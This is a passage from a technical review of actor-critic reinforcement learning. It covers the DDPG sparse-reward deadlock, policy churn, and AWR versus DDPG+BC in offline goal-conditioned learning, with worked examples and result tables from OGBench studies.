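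Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (|a − aᵢ|² + c(Q_max − Qᵢ))

Here Q_max is the largest of the N values and c ≥ 0 controls the smoothing. Control points closer to the action a get more weight. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no action has a value above Q_max. As a approaches the best control point, that point's weight grows without limit and the average approaches Q_max. The critic's maximum is therefore always at a control point, and the agent can find it by comparing N numbers.

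For example, if control points at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have values 1, 3 and 2, and c is 0.1, then the weights at a = 0.25 are about 1.3, 16 and 6.2, which gives a value of 2.63. The maximum is 3, at a = 0. Korkmaz and colleagues prove that, for a given state, enough control points can approximate any continuous function of the action as closely as desired.

The formula dates from 1993, but earlier attempts to combine it with deep networks performed poorly. Q3C makes several changes. The second network takes each proposed action as an input, so similar actions get similar values. Only the control points with the largest weights affect the value of an action. Q3C also uses a penalty to keep the points from clustering, and it rescales values within the weights so that large rewards don't outweigh the distances. With these changes, Q3C performed about as well as TD3 on standard control tasks and better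 than actor-critic methods on tasks with restricted actions.

Except when exploring, a Q3C agent always takes the action its critic values most, as an agent with a few discrete actions does, but that action may still be poor. Korkmaz and colleagues tested single-task agents. In a goal-conditioned version, the network that proposes control points would also need the goal as an input, and it could place them badly for a new goal. A good action far from every control point would then get a value that mostly reflects other actions.

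### Flat regions and the sparse-reward deadlock

An actor can also stop learning where the critic's value does not change with the action. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, studied this in a task simple enough to analyse completely. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves by up to 0.1 in either direction per step. Reaching any negative position gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so a single step to the left succeeds.

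DDPG with its usual exploration noise solved the task in 94% of runs. To rule out poor exploration as the cause of the failures, the researchers made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, which gives any policy at least a 5% chance of success on the first step. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run, the actor moved right by 0.1 from every position, even though its training batches regularly contained rewarded steps to the left.

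The failure develops in four steps:

1. **The actor drifts.** Before the agent finds any reward, training still changes both networks. In a version of the task with no rewards at all, the actor quickly moved to one extreme, always left or always right.
2. **The critic learns the value of the actor's behaviour.** If the actor always goes right, a step that ends below 0 is worth 1. Any other step is worth 0, because the actor will never turn back. So Q(s, a) is 1 if s + a < 0 and 0 otherwise.
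3. **The actor stops changing.** DDPG adjusts the actor according to the slope of Q at the actor's own action. At a = 0.1 the critic is flat, so the slope is zero.
4. **The critic stops changing.** For a step that doesn't end the episode, the target is r + γQ(s′, 0.1), which is 0 because both terms are 0. For a successful step the target is 1. The critic already outputs these values, so its loss is zero.

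At position 0, the critic gives a step of −0.05 a value of 1 and the actor's step of 0.1 a value of 0. The critic ranks the two correctly, and the value gap is as large as it can be, but the actor's update doesn't use the value of any other action. The critic is less useful farther from the reward. At position 0.15, no single step can reach a negative position, so every action has a value of 0, although two steps to the left would succeed.

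Switching to data from the optimal policy after 20,000 steps did not help the runs that were already stuck. Success depended on how early the agent first found the reward.

| First reward | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Within 50 steps | 100% |
| After more than 50 steps | 96% |
| After more than 1,600 steps | 87% |

The actor drifts to the right in about half of runs, so the idealised argument predicts far more failures than the 1% observed. A neural network cannot reproduce the sudden step from 1 to 0 exactly, so it usually produces a gradual slope that the actor can follow back to the reward. In one failed run, the network instead produced a dip between the actor's action and the rewarded actions, which left the actor stuck on a local peak.

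Matheron and colleagues also tested a fix, DDPG-argmax. For each state in the batch, it samples 100 actions, finds the one with the highest value and trains the actor to reproduce it. This uses the critic's values rather than its slope, so the actor can still learn when the critic is flat around the actor's current action. Success quickly reached 100%. DDPG-argmax also outperformed DDPG on sparse-reward versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, a simulated arm-reaching task, although the researchers caution that other problems may affect DDPG there. A hundred samples cover a one-dimensional action well, but the method scales poorly to actions with many dimensions.

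SAC also solved the simple task. Its actor samples actions from a distribution, so its updates use the critic at more than one point. The corridor agent that always went left escaped a similar situation because its actor's loss included the values of both directions.

These experiments did not test whether an actor gets stuck for some goals and not others. Sparse rewards are standard for goal-reaching agents, but hindsight relabelling may protect them from the deadlock. It counts the first episode as a success for the goal it ended at, before the actor has had much time to drift. DDPG with relabelling succeeded on the arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which fits this explanation, but the extra rewards could have helped even without a deadlock.

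### A preferred action that keeps moving

Even an actor that could find the critic's highest-valued action would need time to reach it. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, classify algorithms by how they update the actor and the critic. In Q-learning, the policy always takes the current critic's highest-valued action, whereas an actor-critic method moves the actor only one gradient step towards higher values before the critic changes again. How far the actor falls behind depends partly on how fast the highest-valued action changes.

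*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this speed in agents that play Atari games, which have no separate actor and choose among at most 18 actions. After a single update, the critic's preferred action changed in about 9% of stored states for one agent, DoubleDQN, and 6% for another, R2D2. At a rate of 10% per update, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

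If an actor matched DoubleDQN's critic in every state, one more update to the critic would make them disagree in about 9% of states. An actor several updates behind could disagree more often, although some changes to the critic would reverse earlier ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because the study has no actor and its agents receive no goal.

Most of these changes in the preferred action do not improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving. Small action gaps are part of the reason. The changes became much less frequent with a learning rule that widens the gaps, like the one Bellemare and colleagues tested on the bicycle. Keeping the data fixed, or training on observed returns instead of the critic's estimates, made little difference. Replacing the deep network with a linear function greatly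 reduced the changes.

In another test, an older copy of the critic chose the actions while the current critic kept learning. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the exploration benefit of the critic's changes, though some games gained from more frequent refreshes. An actor that lags behind its critic may therefore have a high disagreement rate and still collect useful data.

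Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extend the analysis to agents with a separate actor. They define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the current training batch. Suppose an update corrects an error δ in the critic's value for one state and action. The value of another pair then changes by approximately

α × k × δ

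where α is the learning rate and k measures how much the two values depend on the same weights. In the long-corridor example, a critic with small errors gave right a value of 0.600 and left a value of 0.598 at 50 steps from the goal. If an update elsewhere raises the value of left by 0.003 and leaves right unchanged, the preferred action flips. In a network that takes the goal as an input, training on one goal could cause such a flip for another.

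The actor's output churns in the same way, and Tang and Berseth describe how the two kinds of churn reinforce each other. A change in the critic alters the slope that the actor follows in its next update. The actor's changed action then enters the critic's target and alters what the critic learns. Their remedy, CHAIN, penalizes changes in the networks' outputs on a separate batch of data. It reduced churn and improved learning on several sets of tasks, including continuous control and offline datasets. Their analysis, too, concerns policies that depend only on the state.

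With continuous actions, a small change in the critic can also make its preferred action jump a long way. Suppose the critic has a peak of 1.00 at a = −0.8 and another of 0.99 at a = 0.8. Raising the second peak by 0.02 increases the maximum value only from 1.00 to 1.01, but it moves the preferred action by 1.6. *AFU* (2024) presents this as a reason to train the critic without relying on an actor, because a learner can track the maximum value smoothly even when the best action jumps.

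The same difference arises when the goal changes instead of the critic. Suppose a goal moves gradually from left to right behind a wall. The length of the shortest route, and so the best value, changes gradually, but the best first action switches abruptly from going left to going right. An actor that has learned the correct actions for goals on both sides of the switch may output something in between for a goal near it and drive the agent into the wall. Going left and going right are almost equally good for that goal, but the action between them could be much worse than both.

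## How do methods that keep the actor close to its data limit its use of the critic?

Offline methods usually train the actor both to choose actions that the critic values highly and to stay close to the actions in the dataset. Staying close protects the agent from the critic's errors, but it also keeps the actor from choosing actions that the critic may correctly rate higher. How much this hurts performance depends on the training objective. Actors that can choose actions outside the dataset usually do better than actors that only copy the best actions in it, although this does not hold for every critic.

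### Why offline actors stay near their data

Suppose a dataset of a robot arm handling a block contains only slow movements, and the faster ones worked better. A critic trained on these data may extend the trend and give the highest value to a very fast movement, which would knock the block off the table. An offline agent cannot try this movement and learn from the result, and an actor that looks for the highest value tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates in this way. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, call it critical to keep the policy near the data, because the critic probably overestimates actions outside them.

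A critic that is accurate on recorded actions can still steer the actor toward worse actions. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) takes already trained actors for simulated robots and shifts each action in the direction that increases a separately trained critic's value. The critic is reliable on the data, but on hopping robots these shifts can lead to actions that the data do not support, and episodes end early.

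### Two objectives applied to one state

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is behaviour cloning in which better actions count for more. It maximises

J(AWR) = E[exp(α(Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g))) log π(a | s, g)]

where the average runs over recorded states and actions, paired with relabelled goals. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. If α is 0, every action has the same weight and AWR reduces to plain behaviour cloning. A larger α concentrates the weight on actions with a high advantage.

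The exponential comes from a trade-off between value and similarity to the data. Suppose a policy earns the advantage of its actions but pays a penalty β for each unit of divergence from the policy that produced the data. As Frans and colleagues explain, the best policy under this penalty is proportional to

π_data(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/β)

where A is the advantage. AWR trains a network to imitate this policy, with α = 1/β. An action that the data policy never takes has probability zero here, however highly the critic rates it.

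The other common objective, DDPG+BC, adds a cloning term to the actor's objective in DDPG:

J(DDPG+BC) = E[Q(s, μ(s, g), g) + λ log π(a | s, g)]

Here μ(s, g) is the mean of the actor's distribution and a is the recorded action. With λ = 0 the actor only maximizes the critic's value, and with a very large λ it only clones the recorded actions. Papers often write α for both weights, although raising one strengthens the critic's influence and raising the other weakens it. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes the cloning term as a way to keep the actor from exploiting the critic outside the data.

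Suppose the dataset contains the actions 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the same state and goal. The critic's value for an action a is −(a − 0.8)², which is highest at 0.8, an action that is not in the data. The actor outputs a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and executes the mean.

With α = 3, AWR gives the three actions weights of 0.147, 0.340 and 0.619. (V is the same for all three, so it scales the weights equally and can be left out.) The mean that maximises the objective is the weighted average of the actions:

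(0.147 × 0 + 0.340 × 0.2 + 0.619 × 0.4) / (0.147 + 0.340 + 0.619) = 0.29

Setting the derivative of the DDPG+BC objective to zero gives a mean of (1.6 + 0.2λ)/(2 + λ). With λ = 1, the mean is 0.6, which is beyond every action in the data.

| Objective | Actor's action | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| AWR, α = 3 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| AWR, α = 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| AWR, α → ∞ | 0.40 | 0.16 |
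| DDPG+BC, λ = 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| DDPG+BC, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| DDPG+BC, λ = 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Each of these actors has reached the optimum of its own objective, so the value gaps come from staying near the data, not from poor optimisation. AWR can never close the gap completely, because a weighted average of actions cannot exceed the largest of them.

An actor with a smaller value gap can perform worse. The critic has no data above 0.4, so its high estimate for 0.8 is an extrapolation. If the true value peaks at 0.4 and then falls, the actor that outputs 0.6 may do worse than the one that outputs 0.37, even though the critic assigns 0.6 a higher value.

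*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR to keep actions within the range of the data, but AWR's actions can also be risky. If the recorded actions lead around both sides of a wall, the mean of a single normal distribution fitted to them can lead straight into it. An actor that can represent two peaks would avoid this problem.

### Varying the critic's data and the actor's data

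Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, investigated whether offline agents are limited more by the critic or by how the actor uses it. They chose methods that finish training the critic without an actor and then train an actor from it, so they could give the two networks different amounts of data. For example, they could pair a critic trained on the full dataset with an actor trained on a small part of it.

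The data-scaling matrix is a grid, made for each combination of methods, with the amount of critic data along one side and the amount of actor data along the other. The actor is the bottleneck if performance improves only with more actor data, and the critic is if it improves only with more critic data. The study covered 16 settings (eight environments with two kinds of critic in each) and three ways to use the critic: AWR, DDPG+BC and reranking. In reranking, the agent samples up to 64 actions from a cloned policy and executes the one with the highest value. With eight random seeds per grid cell, the study took 15,488 runs.

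DDPG+BC did as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 settings. Two of the environments require the agent to reach goals. In one, a four-legged robot called the Ant walks through a maze, and in the other, a robot arm rearranges objects to match a target image. The table gives average scores for these tasks over the whole grid, with standard deviations.

| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Reranking |
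|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | GCIQL | 51 ± 2 | 58 ± 2 | 58 ± 1 |
| Ant maze | CRL | 37 ± 2 | 58 ± 2 | 51 ± 2 |
| Arm with images | GCIQL | 23 ± 2 | 20 ± 2 | 14 ± 2 |
| Arm with images | CRL | 13 ± 1 | 16 ± 2 | 15 ± 1 |

In the ant maze, changing the actor objective from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the score with the CRL critic from 37 to 58. GCIQL's critic seems much better than CRL's when the actor is trained with AWR, but the two score the same with DDPG+BC. A researcher who used only AWR could therefore blame the CRL critic for a weakness in the actor's training.

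The arm task with the GCIQL critic is the one exception among the 16 settings, and AWR leads there by only 3 points, not much more than the standard deviations. On this task, changing the critic also affects AWR's score more (23 against 13) than changing the objective does with either critic. The other 15 settings include near-ties, such as a single-goal maze where both objectives scored 0.

AWR and DDPG+BC differed most when the data was poor. One dataset for a simulated walking robot came from an agent that explored without a task, so few of its actions were good for running. With implicit Q-learning critics, AWR scored 99 on this dataset and DDPG+BC scored 191. In the ant maze, the data came from a noisy expert whose actions were already useful, so AWR lost less by keeping to them.

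Park and colleagues also varied the strength of cloning. In the ant maze, AWR's performance depended mainly on the amount of actor data, whatever the value of α. DDPG+BC behaved the same way when λ was large, but with a small λ its performance depended mainly on the amount of critic data. At λ = 1, DDPG+BC performed well across the whole grid, even when both networks had only 100,000 transitions. This supports the idea that AWR leaves part of the critic's information unused.

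The study covers only continuous actions. It also uses the best cloning strength for each cell, which someone with a fixed dataset and no way to test the agent may not be able to find. Frans and colleagues call the strength a highly sensitive setting in both objectives, and they propose a method that postpones the choice. They train one network to produce both ordinary recorded actions and those with a non-negative advantage. The user can then exaggerate the difference between the two when the agent acts, without retraining it. Performance improves as the exaggeration grows, but breaks down past a certain point.

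*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its actor with DDPG+BC because of that method's reported advantage over AWR.

### Three explanations for AWR's weakness

Park and colleagues offer three possible reasons why AWR does worse. The first, as in the three-action example, is that AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC's can go beyond it. A plot of both actors' actions on the walking robot is consistent with this. AWR's actions cluster around the centre of the action range, while DDPG+BC's are more spread out.

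The second reason is that AWR learns from fewer examples than the dataset contains. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so a few actions can dominate training. In the ant maze with 100,000 transitions and α = 3, the AWR actor fitted its training data increasingly well but did badly on validation data. DDPG+BC uses no such weights, so every state in the dataset contributes to its training.

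The third reason is that AWR's weights are always positive, so the objective rewards the actor for making every recorded action more likely, including the bad ones. When a state has several recorded actions, they compete for probability, which must add up to 1. But in continuous tasks a state rarely occurs twice. If a state's only recorded action has an advantage of −2, its weight with α = 3 is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. A network that can fit each state separately still does best by reproducing that action, since no other recorded action competes with it. If this is true of every state, AWR becomes behaviour cloning and the critic has no influence.

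The experiments do not show how much each reason contributes. The third is a theoretical possibility, and the evidence for each of the first two comes from a single environment.

### Four critics with the same actor objective

OGBench's standard scores do not compare critics fairly, because its methods do not all train their actors the same way. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained actors from all four critics with AWR on two ant mazes, medium and large, and two robot-arm tasks. In Cube, the arm moves a single block. In Scene, it handles a block, a drawer and a window, and must sometimes press a button to unlock the drawer or window first.

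For each critic and task, the experiment covered 64 combinations of learning rate and α, with five seeds each. Training had four phases, and after each phase every combination restarted from the best network so far. The table gives the best combination's success rate in percent, with the average over all 64 in brackets.

| Task | GCIQL | GCIVL | QRL | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 70 (34) | 74 (49) | 84 (66) | 83 (67) |
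| Large ant maze | 24 (16) | 17 (9) | 55 (38) | 54 (36) |
| Cube | 77 (53) | 91 (70) | 18 (7) | 28 (12) |
| Scene | 87 (64) | 73 (55) | 22 (13) | 19 (10) |

QRL and CRL did best in the mazes, and GCIQL and GCIVL did best with the robot arm. OGBench's results follow the same pattern, even though its actor objectives differ. On the medium maze, QRL reaches 88% and CRL 95%, against 71% for GCIQL. On Scene, QRL reaches 5% and CRL 19%, against 51% for GCIQL. The choice of actor objective therefore does not explain the whole difference between the critics.

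The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. On the medium maze, 59% of QRL's combinations and 66% of CRL's came within a tenth of the method's best success rate, compared with 3% for GCIQL and GCIVL, or two combinations out of 64. Restarting from the best network increases these shares, but QRL still had more good combinations than GCIQL without restarts.

Most of this sensitivity comes from the learning rate, which affects both the critic and the actor. In a simple linear fit, α explained at most 7% of the variation in success in any task. Making AWR follow the critic more strongly therefore had little effect on success within the range tested, which agrees with Park and colleagues' ant maze results.

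AWR actors also did worse on new pairings of familiar states and goals. With the medium maze's "stitch" dataset, where the agent must combine short trajectories, every method's best success rate fell by roughly a third or more. GCIVL's fell from 74% to 48%, and CRL's from 85% to 51%. The stitch runs had no restarts, so the dataset may not account for the whole drop.

### Ranking goals is not ranking actions

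Töpperwien and colleagues then examined the advantages that each critic passes to AWR. For a recorded action, they compared its advantage for a goal reached later in the same trajectory with its advantage for a random goal from the dataset. A critic ranks the pair correctly if the goal from the same trajectory gets the higher advantage. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

They also measured how unevenly AWR spreads its weight over a batch of B actions. The effective share of the data is

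(Σ wᵢ)² / (B Σ wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the weight of action i. It equals 1 if all weights are the same and approaches 1/B if a single action has nearly all the weight. In the three-action example it is 0.78 at α = 3 and 0.43 at α = 10.

| Task | Critic | Later goal ranked above random goal | Effective share of data | Weight on top 5% of actions | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | GCIQL | 47% | 0.14 | 49% | 70% |
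| Medium ant maze | GCIVL | 56% | 0.47 | 15% | 74% |
| Medium ant maze | QRL | 55% | 0.54 | 11% | 84% |
| Medium ant maze | CRL | 53% | 0.33 | 25% | 83% |
| Scene | GCIQL | 41% | 0.13 | 56% | 87% |
| Scene | GCIVL | 67% | 0.52 | 14% | 73% |
| Scene | QRL | 58% | 0.47 | 15% | 22% |
| Scene | CRL | 56% | 0.45 | 18% | 19% |

On Scene, QRL ranks the later goal higher in 58% of comparisons and GCIQL in only 41%, which is worse than guessing. Yet GCIQL's best actor succeeds 87% of the time and QRL's only 22%. (The rankings and weights are averages over all 64 combinations, while the success rate is that of the best one. Plots of the individual combinations show the same mismatch.)

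This result is less strange than it seems, because AWR needs a different ranking. To reach a given goal, the actor must know which action is best for that goal. The test instead keeps the action fixed and asks which goal suits it better. Suppose an arm can close its gripper around a block or beside it, and two critics give these advantages:

| Action | Critic A, later goal | Critic A, random goal | Critic B, later goal | Critic B, random goal |
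|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close around the block | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Close beside the block | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Critic A ranks the later goal first for both actions, so it gets a perfect score on the test. But for the later goal, it ranks closing the gripper beside the block above the correct action, and the arm would miss. Critic B gets every goal comparison wrong but still ranks the correct action first.

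Adding to every advantage a number that depends only on the state and goal can change the order of the goals for a given action, but not the order of the actions for a given goal. Adding a number that depends only on the state and action does the reverse. Ranking the goals correctly therefore doesn't guarantee ranking the actions correctly, or vice versa.

One objection is that the later goal may be a poor match for the recorded action. In the mazes, 63% to 67% of recorded actions brought the robot closer to the later goal. In the arm tasks, only 26% to 31% brought the objects closer to their goal positions, partly because an arm must approach a block before moving it. When the researchers kept only the actions that made progress, QRL's figure on Scene rose to 63% and GCIQL's stayed at 41%, so the mismatch remained.

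Changing a single critic produced the same separation. On Cube, the researchers trained GCIVL's critic using three or five recorded rewards, instead of one, before adding the critic's own estimate of later rewards. The average advantage of later goals over random ones rose from 0.16 with one reward to 0.43 with three and 0.74 with five, but the best success rate fell from 91% to 71% and then 66%.

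Töpperwien and colleagues suggest that GCIQL succeeds on Scene because its critic takes the action as an input and can identify useful contact movements. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GCIVL's actor still reaches 73% with a critic that does not take the action as an input. Comparing different actions in the same state for the same goal would test the suggestion directly, but none of their measures does this.

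The weights complicate Park and colleagues' second explanation. GCIQL concentrates its weight more than any other critic in every task, yet it has the most successful actor on Scene. Among CRL's combinations on the medium maze, returns were higher when the weights were more concentrated (the correlation between effective share and return was −0.86), but for GCIQL there was almost no relationship. A small effective share can cause overfitting, but it can also mean the actor is copying the few actions worth copying.

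### The same critics without AWR

In an appendix, Töpperwien and colleagues replaced AWR with DDPG+BC for three of the critics. They could not do this for GCIVL because its critic doesn't assign values to actions, and so has no gradient with respect to them. The last column compares the DDPG+BC actor's amount of training with the AWR actor's.

| Task | Critic | AWR, best (average) | DDPG+BC, best (average) | Training relative to AWR |
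|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | GCIQL | 70 (34) | 82 (56) | 1.0 times |
| Medium ant maze | CRL | 83 (67) | 99 (87) | 3.5 times |
| Medium ant maze | QRL | 84 (66) | 58 (33) | 2.1 times |
| Cube | GCIQL | 77 (53) | 92 (49) | 0.86 times |
| Cube | CRL | 28 (12) | 35 (13) | 3.15 times |
| Cube | QRL | 18 (7) | 12 (4) | More |

The GCIQL result in the maze is the clearest evidence for DDPG+BC, because the amount of training was the same. CRL's gains could come partly from longer training. QRL did worse in both tasks despite training for longer. Its critic estimates values only for states, so its DDPG+BC actor depends on a learned model to predict how each action changes the state. Errors in this model can distort the gradient the actor follows.

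Park and colleagues advise using an objective like DDPG+BC with any critic. Their experiments included only critics that estimate the value of actions directly, and the QRL result suggests that the advice should be limited to those critics. On Cube, changing the objective did not change the ranking of the critics. CRL and QRL stayed far behind GCIQL, so AWR was not the main cause of their failure there.

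For CRL and GCIQL, the researchers also removed AWR and let the critic choose among actions proposed by a goal-conditioned cloned policy. In the medium maze, this policy alone succeeded 37% of the time. The best success rate was 80% with CRL's critic choosing, but 26% with GCIQL's. GCIQL's critics had produced good actors with both AWR and DDPG+BC, yet they chose badly when picking actions directly. On Cube, the cloned policy succeeded 3% of the time, so even a perfect critic might have had no good action to choose.

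## Which goals do the actor and the critic each learn from?

In many offline agents, the critic learns from state-goal pairs that the actor never trains on. Both networks use the same trajectories, but their goals come from separate relabelling rules. The critic's goals usually include random states from other trajectories, while the actor's goals are often only states that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. Relabelling can also mislead both networks where outcomes are random, because it favours lucky attempts over unlucky ones.

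### Hindsight replay gives both networks the same goals

In hindsight experience replay, both networks learn from the same batches of original and substitute goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing k substitute goals for each recorded transition:

- **Final:** the last state of the episode.
- **Future:** k random states from later in the same episode.
- **Episode:** k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
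- **Random:** k random states from the whole of training so far.

The future rule did best, with k equal to 4 or 8, so one record in five or one in nine keeps its original goal. Every rule except the random one solved the pushing and lifting tasks almost perfectly, but only the future rule did so on the sliding task. Performance got worse when k was above 8, which the researchers attribute to the small share of original goals left in the buffer. Under the future rule, only the records with original goals can show the agent failing to reach a goal.

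### OGBench gives them different goals

Park and colleagues train the critics in GCIQL and GCIVL on one mixture of goals and the actors on another. The actors' mixture depends on the dataset but is the same for AWR and DDPG+BC.

| Network and data | Current state | Later state, nearer ones favoured | Later state, all equally likely | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, all datasets | 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
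| Actor, most datasets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Actor, "stitch" data | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Actor, "explore" data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The explore data come from a robot that changes direction at random every ten steps.

The critic needs the current state as a goal because OGBench's reward is 0 when the agent is at the goal and −1 otherwise. If every reward in training were −1, a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 would satisfy the Bellman equation for every state and goal, and the critic could not distinguish near goals from distant ones.

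The two networks also train on goals at different distances. The critic's later states lie k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so when γ is 0.99 they are 100 steps away on average, and only 5% are more than 300 steps away. The actor draws uniformly from the rest of the trajectory, so from the first step of a 1,000-step trajectory, about 70% of its goals are more than 300 steps away. Within a single trajectory, the actor therefore trains more on distant goals than the critic does. The critic's other distant goals come from its random draws, and the data may contain no complete route to them.

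QRL trains its critic on random goals. CRL's critic is a classifier that compares one positive goal, a later state, with negative goals taken from all the other records in the batch. OGBench uses batches of 1,024, so each recorded action gets one positive goal and 1,023 negative ones.

In the original contrastive method, the actor trained on random goals too. Eysenbach and colleagues drew states and goals separately from the replay buffer and trained the actor to raise the critic's score for each pair. In their offline experiments, they trained the actor on future states as goals instead, but they also added a behavioral cloning term and enlarged the networks, so the results do not isolate the effect of changing the goals.

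### A start on one trajectory and a goal on another

One recorded trajectory in a maze passes through W in the west, a junction X, and then E in the east. Another passes through S in the south, X, and then N in the north. The agent must go from W to N, so it should step east to X and then north.

GCIQL's critic can work out the value of this route in three steps, each from a different kind of goal:

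1. With N as both state and goal, the value is 0.
2. With N as a later goal for the step north from X, the value is −1 + 0.99 × 0 = −1. The other recorded action at X, east, leads away from N, so V(X, N) approaches −1.
3. With N as a random goal for the step east from W, the value is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99.

Without random goals, the critic would never train on the last pair. Even with them, the data contain no other action at W, so the critic must extrapolate to estimate the value of a step north from there.

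An actor that trains only with later states as goals never trains at W with N as the goal. Its examples at W all show a step east, and its examples with goal N all show a step north. When it is at W with goal N, it will correctly go east if it gives more weight to the state, and north into a wall if it gives more weight to the goal.

CRL's critic trains on W with goal N, but only as a negative example. If it fitted these two trajectories exactly, its score for going from W to N would be log 0, as if the goal were unreachable. It can give a useful score only by generalising from similar states and goals.

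| Method | Has the critic trained on W with goal N? | Has the actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight replay, future rule | Only if N was the original goal | Only if N was the original goal |
| GCIQL, most OGBench data | Yes | No |
| GCIQL, stitch or explore data | Yes | Yes |
| Contrastive RL, original version | Yes, as a negative example | Yes |
| Contrastive RL, offline version | Yes, as a negative example | No |

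In a real dataset, "yes" means only that the rule can produce the pair. A dataset of a million states has a trillion possible pairs, and OGBench's million training steps draw about 300 million random goals, enough for 0.03% of those pairs. Two ants that cross the same junction also have different joint angles, so the critic must treat the two states as nearly equivalent. It still has an advantage over the actor because it has trained on many similar combinations of state and goal.

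### Why the actor rarely gets random goals

Park and colleagues found that giving the actor the critic's random goals usually made performance worse, except on the stitch and explore data. The change might have been expected to help by making new pairings familiar to the actor. This result is the most direct evidence on changing only the actor's goals, but they report no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

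They found the same in Scene and Puzzle, although those tasks require the agent to combine parts of different trajectories. With an actor trained only on later states, GCIQL solved the smallest button puzzle in 95% of attempts. That puzzle has only 512 patterns, so some test pairs may occur within a single trajectory by chance. The researchers take the result to mean that the actor can handle some pairings it never trained on, but call it unsatisfying that this depends on how the network happens to generalise.

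They leave open why random goals do not work better. A likely reason is that the recorded action was unrelated to the random goal. In the maze example, random goals add a record of the agent stepping east from X with N as its goal. Plain cloning would copy that step as readily as the correct one. AWR can give it less weight, but only if the critic gives the two actions clearly different values.

The difference in value between a correct and a wrong action (the action gap) shrinks as the goal gets farther away. For example, if a wrong step adds two steps to the path, then with OGBench's rewards and α = 10, AWR gives that step practically no weight when the goal is 5 steps away. When the goal is 300 steps away, the wrong step gets 38% of the correct step's weight, even with a perfect critic. A later state from the same trajectory is a safer goal for the actor, because the recorded action was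 at least part of a path that reached it.

### Lucky outcomes

A later state can be a misleading goal when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot must cross a ditch. Jumping gets it across in one step half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck in the ditch. Taking a bridge always gets it across in two steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, jumping is worth 0.5 and the bridge is worth 0.9.

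The robot jumps 100 times, and in ten of these attempts its goal is the far bank. Half the jumps succeed, whatever the goal. Relabelling with k = 4 then gives the critic these records of jumps with the far bank as the goal:

| Records | Successes | Failures | Estimated value of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Relabelled goals | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both | 205 | 5 | 0.98 |

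The 50 robots that fell in get the ditch as their substitute goal, so their failures to reach the far bank mostly disappear. The critic now rates jumping above taking the bridge. This hindsight bias is worse when the agent has many goals. If all 100 jumps had been aimed at the far bank, the critic's estimate for jumping would be 0.83, and it would still rate the bridge higher.

Random goals restore some of the failures, because they can pair a robot in the ditch with the far bank as its goal. But if the far bank made up 1% of the states in the dataset, OGBench's critic mixture would lower the estimate only from 1.00 to 0.99. GCIQL averages over next states without bias when the goal is fixed, and in that sense Park and colleagues correctly describe it as unbiased in random environments, unlike GCIVL. But its estimates are still biased when the goal itself depends on what happened after the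 action.

OGBench's teleport mazes test how methods handle lucky outcomes. Stepping into a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. The table compares success rates (%) in these mazes with those in the large maze, which is the same size but has no teleporters.

| Critic | Ant, large | Ant, teleport | Point, large | Point, teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
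| GCIQL | 34 | 35 | 34 | 24 |
| GCIVL | 16 | 39 | 45 | 45 |
| QRL | 75 | 35 | 86 | 4 |
| CRL | 83 | 53 | 39 | 24 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods that learn values only for states, such as QRL, handle randomness less well, and that CRL is generally robust. QRL's collapse in the point maze fits this conclusion, but GCIVL also learns values only for states, and its scores did not fall. The two mazes also differ in layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hindsight bias.

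### Corrections for hindsight bias

One correction comes from CRL's negative examples, which pair actions with goals regardless of the outcome and so show how often a goal turns up by chance. If the robot stays where it lands, the discounted probability of being on the far bank later is 0.5 for jumping and 0.9 for the bridge. An ideal CRL critic therefore scores the bridge higher by log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, even though every positive example is a relabelled success.

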